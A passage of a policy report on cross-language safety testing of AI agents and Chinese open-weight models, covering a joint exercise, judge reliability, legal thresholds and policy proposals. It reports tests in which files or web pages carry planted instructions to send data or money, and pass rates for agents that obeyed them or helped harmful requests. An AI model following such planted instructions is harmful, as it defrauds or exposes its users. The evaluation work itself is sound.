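Singapore led the other half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. In others the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to send data or money to a third party. A third group had no attacker, but the agent could still make a careless mistake, such as posting a password when asked to post tweets from a file that contained one.

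When a request was harmful, an agent passed only if it refused outright. On the other tasks, it had to avoid the harm without refusing the legitimate work. Model A, a larger closed model, passed an average of 46 per cent of tasks across the languages, and Model B, a smaller open-weight model, passed 23 per cent. The table shows their pass rates in English and Mandarin Chinese.

| Type of task | Model A, English | Model A, Chinese | Model B, English | Model B, Chinese |
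|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for help with fraud | 56% | 38% | 44% | 28% |
| User asks for sensitive information | 34% | 17% | 10% | 21% |
| Planted instruction to commit fraud | 31% | 8% | 23% | 8% |
| Planted instruction to leak data | 84% | 56% | 4% | 20% |
| Risk of an accidental leak | 72% | 68% | 12% | 48% |

Model A did worse in Chinese on every type of task. Model B did worse on fraud but better on leaks. Its pass rate on accidental leaks rose from 12 per cent in English to 48 per cent in Chinese, but the English rate was low mostly because it failed to use the tools, so the rise doesn't mean it was four times as careful in Chinese. Some of the differences also rest on very few tasks. Model A's pass rate on planted fraud instructions fell from 31 to 8 per cent, which is from four of the 13 tasks to one. The testers ran each task once per model and language, and errors in translating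 the tools caused some failures.

The Korean results are more informative because the testers published how each answer changed between English and Korean. Of the 112 answers that passed in English, 50 failed in Korean, while 9 of the 127 that failed in English passed in Korean. About a quarter of the results changed when the testers translated the task, mostly for the worse. Clumsy translation may explain some of these changes, but a product operating in a language its maker hasn't tested would have similar problems.

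Safety tests often use another model as the judge, as many of the experiments on Chinese models did. In this exercise, two models judged the agents' behaviour, and native speakers checked their verdicts. Each verdict was either pass or fail, so random guessing would disagree with the native speakers about 50 per cent of the time. On English tasks, the better judge disagreed with them on 12 per cent of fraud tasks and 20 per cent of leak tasks. On Chinese tasks, the corresponding figures were 34 and 52 per cent. The other judge did worse in both languages, with 65 per cent disagreement on Chinese leak tasks.

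The Chinese figures probably overstate the judges' errors. They seem to include answers that the human graders marked as impossible to grade, often because Model B had crashed, while the exercise's overall figures exclude such answers. The judges were generally too lenient, but in Chinese they were stricter than the human graders. An automated test could therefore make a model look safer in one language than in another even if it behaved the same way in both.

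### The language of the request, the page and the reply

The joint exercise translated the whole task, so it could not show which part of the translation mattered. In October 2026, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, varied the parts separately. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help with the request. An agent could stop in two places, by declining to open the page or by refusing to help after reading it. The chance that it did neither is

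P(opens the page and helps) = P(opens the page) × P(helps, given that it opened the page).

The average share of pages opened rose from 47 per cent in English to 67 per cent in six other languages when only the language of the request changed. The largest increases came in languages with little text on the web, such as Igbo and Lao. The table shows the results for the six larger models in Chinese. The last column multiplies the two rates.

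| Model | Developer | Opened the page, English → Chinese | Then helped, English → Chinese | Did both, English → Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 21% → 24% | 44% → 76% | 9% → 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 49% → 44% | 21% → 49% | 11% → 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 40% → 44% | 74% → 82% | 29% → 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 46% → 64% | 47% → 71% | 22% → 45% |
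| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 34% → 47% | 77% → 78% | 26% → 37% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Alibaba | 32% → 44% | 35% → 54% | 11% → 24% |

All six models, including the Chinese one, were more likely to do harm when the user wrote in Chinese. A Chinese developer's model is therefore not necessarily safer in Chinese, though one Qwen model is thin evidence about other Chinese models. An English-only test of GPT-4.1 would have missed half of the risk to users who write in Chinese.

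Translating only the web page made no consistent difference. The models usually still answered in English, the language of the request. When Nawal and colleagues required the four closed models to answer in the page's language instead, the rate of harmful answers rose from 50 to 57 per cent. Most of the increase came in Chinese and Hindi, where it averaged 12 percentage points. For a product maker, the languages in which users write and the agent replies matter more than the language of the documents it reads.

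A low rate of harmful answers can also mean that the model didn't understand. Nawal and colleagues used an automated judge to sort the four smallest models' harmless answers in Chinese and Hindi. It classed only 40 per cent as real refusals. In 52 per cent, the model cited the language as a problem or gave a useless answer. Such a model may become more dangerous as its Chinese improves. People did not check the judge's sorting. GPT-4o also did the main scoring of harmful answers, but native speakers agreed with those scores on 85 per cent of a sample in English and 81 per cent in Chinese.

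### Who can test which models

CAISI and UK AISI have the widest access. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for testing before and after release. This kind of cooperation lets the institutes run American models with their system-level safeguards off. CAISI's comparison with GLM-5.2 also included Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the House Homeland Security Committee describes as "deemed too dangerous for general release".

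| Tester | Closed US models | Chinese open-weight models | Closed Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI | yes, including versions without filters | yes, on their own servers | mainly as customers |
| Chinese institutes | only as customers, and not from mainland China | yes, on their own servers | with the developer's cooperation |
| A company choosing a model | only as a customer | yes, with enough hardware | only as a customer |

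Testers can run downloaded weights without anyone's permission, but before a release they depend on a host. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights, the hosting arrangement limited them to a selection of hacking tests. They estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for the other models.

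Chinese institutes publish evaluations too. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory released a risk management framework with the consultancy Concordia AI, and a technical report on its tests of Chinese and American models for dangers such as hacking, deception and self-replication. Western researchers can repeat the tests of open-weight Chinese models on the same weights, but a Chinese institute can't check CAISI's results for an unfiltered GPT-5.5 in this way.

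CAISI and the Chinese institutes appear to have published no joint test of a model. The US and China both help write international standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation, but that standard does not specify how to test whether an agent resists hijacking. The nearest thing to a common method is Inspect, an open-source testing program that UK AISI developed and CAISI uses. A Chinese institute could use it to run the same tests on the same weights and compare results.

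### A Kimi-based coding agent sold in Germany

Suppose a US company trains Kimi K3 further on programming tasks, runs it in an American data centre and sells it as a coding agent to German businesses, whose staff write to it in German. The company has changed the post-training, scaffold, host, filters and language. The table shows how far some published results would still apply to this product.

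| Published result | Does it apply to the product? | What the company should test |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench | only as a starting point, since more training on code can raise hacking skill | hacking skill, after training |
| Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop hacking work | probably, unless the company trains or filters against it | refusals, with its own filters on |
| Attackers hijacked the older Kimi K2 in 4.8% of attempts | no, because the model and scaffold are different | hijacking, from the beginning |
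| Kimi K2.6 refused many political requests set in China | probably in part, because unrelated training tends to leave such restrictions alone | a short set of requests in German and English |
| Kimi K3 recommended Chinese vendors in 1% of English answers | roughly, for English | product recommendations in German |

The hacking result is the least safe to reuse. Hacking skill persisted through small changes in setup in the joint exercise, but K3's rose sharply when Cognition trained the model further. None of the language experiments included German. The closest language they covered was French, in which the joint exercise's Model A passed fewer tasks than in English (51 per cent against 60) and its Model B passed more (35 per cent against 24).

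The company also needs enough tests. If a model fails with probability p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, which for large n is

p ≈ 3 / n.

300 tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Covering German and English, with and without the filters, would take 1,200 tests for each kind of behaviour. Running them would cost about $1,100 at the $0.94 per task that Artificial Analysis measured for Kimi K3 in July. Having a person check each result, at $10 a time, would cost $12,000. The company could have a model judge the results instead, but it would first have to check the model's judgements in German.

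#### Duties under European law

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, the organisation that develops it and places it on the European market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a model can be placed on the market as a download, as an online service or built into a product, so Moonshot became a provider when K3 first became available in Europe. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

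The published tests don't include Moonshot's figure for K3's training compute, but it can be roughly estimated with the formula C ≈ 6 · N · D, where C is the number of training operations, N is the number of weights used for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. If K3 uses the same share of its weights for each token as DeepSeek V3 did, N is about 150 billion. If Moonshot also trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did the earlier Kimi K2, training would have taken about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of which is nearly 5 × 10²⁴.

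The law firm Freshfields explains that if a company can't estimate the original computation, the limit for the most powerful models is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. Harvey trained its legal version of K3 on about 150 chips for two months. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second continuously, the total would be 8 × 10²³ operations, less than a quarter of that limit. The coding company would have to use far more computation in training than Harvey did to become a provider of the model.

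Moonshot's own duties depend partly on the same estimate. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. K3 is probably above this threshold, but the estimate is too rough to be sure. Below the threshold, the provider of a free and open-source model can be exempt from some duties, including giving technical information to companies that build on the model. K3 probably wouldn't qualify for this exemption, because the model must not be monetised and K3's licence requires large businesses that sell access to it to have a separate agreement with Moonshot.

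The coding company can in principle ask Moonshot for information about K3's abilities and limitations, which would help it decide which tests to repeat. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, but it may find it hard to enforce anything against a company in Beijing with no office in Europe. A developer could also rule out European use in its licence. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the company that brings the model to Europe inside a product would then become the provider.

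In this example, the firm that last changed the model's behaviour has no duty as a model provider to report the change, and the provider that does have duties may not know about it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could read it differently. The coding company would still be responsible for its product as an AI system, but the Act's strictest rules for systems cover high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, which do not normally include writing code.

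#### Duties under state law in the United States

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both original training and later modifications. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. By the estimate above, K3's training used about a seventh of the operations needed to reach the threshold. Moonshot would have needed more than 100 trillion training tokens to reach it, and the coding company's additional training would barely change the total.

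New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the same computing threshold and will probably not apply either. Neither state would then require anyone to publish a safety framework for this product or report its serious failures, even if the coding company were large. Because both laws measure danger by training compute, they miss models that perform well for the compute used and derivatives whose risks come from a small amount of extra training.

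### Policy proposals and their objections

#### Disclosing the base model

US officials have discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters in November 2026. AsiaOne describes the plan as a way to discourage use of these models without banning them. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China went further in a joint report that month. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), their recommendations include a standard for recording where a model comes from and an "AI bill of materials", which lists a product's components.

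A disclosure rule would be useful because some companies have hidden their products' base models from customers. Spending records can't replace disclosure, because companies can use open weights without paying the developer. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, although DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and spent at least $5,000 on each.

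However, a label that gives only the country would mislead buyers. A model's country of origin predicts political refusals fairly well, but it predicts hijacking, cheating and exceeding authority poorly. Thomson Reuters' retrained Qwen would also carry the same label as an unaltered copy. A more useful rule would cover models from every country and require disclosure of the exact version, the host and a summary of later training. Buyers could then see which published tests come closest to the product.

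#### Testing by the company that sells the product

The argument about configurations is a reason to test the finished product, and only its maker can do that before every release. But the maker has a conflict of interest, because it chooses the scenarios, the judge and the number of attempts, and it loses sales if the product fails. Small companies would also struggle to test well. In the joint exercise, native speakers from several countries had to check 156 tasks per language, and they still disagreed over borderline cases.

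A regulator could limit the first problem by supplying private test scenarios or by having an outside laboratory repeat a sample of the tests. That would add cost and delay, and a company that updates its agent every week could not wait for a laboratory each time. A more practical rule would require new tests when a company changes the weights, the safeguards or the supported languages, but not when it makes minor changes to the scaffold.

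#### Mutual recognition of tests

Under mutual recognition, one country's authority accepts another's results instead of repeating the work. CAISI and UK AISI already come close to this when they publish a joint assessment. If more countries took part, developers wouldn't have to repeat the same hacking tests, and smaller countries could use results they can't afford to produce.

The strongest objection to recognising another country's safety tests is that countries disagree about which behaviour is safe. Chinese content rules require models to refuse questions that a German school or newspaper would want answered, so passing one country's test could count as evidence of failing the other's. Recognition is more feasible for tests of hacking, biological weapons or agent hijacking, where governments mostly want to prevent the same outcomes. Even for these risks, an accepted test of the original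 weights would be weak evidence of the safety of a heavily retrained product.

#### Restricting Chinese models

Smalley reports that the House committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Part of the case for this is that a model could have harmful behaviour that ordinary tests don't trigger. A government has good reason to be cautious about using such a model to run a power grid, where one rare failure could do serious damage.

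However, restricting what US businesses may buy does not stop people from downloading the weights to cause harm. The committees cite attacks on several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls are also limited, because they work only at certain chokepoints once the weights are public.

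Restrictions would also be hard to apply to models already in use. The committees point out that a company can rename a downloaded model and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months. A company that had to rush that work might switch to a model it had tested less thoroughly.

#### Supporting American open-weight models

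Another approach is to give companies an alternative to Chinese models. A bill that advanced in Congress in September 2026 would promote US open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbor for open weights, which generally means protecting developers from legal liability if they meet certain conditions.

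American open-weight models would reduce the concern about Beijing's influence over training, but not the risks of open release itself. A safe harbor could increase those risks if it protected developers who had tested too little before publishing. The company in the German example would also have to repeat nearly all its tests on an American base model, because its own training, scaffold and language would still differ from those in the developer's tests.
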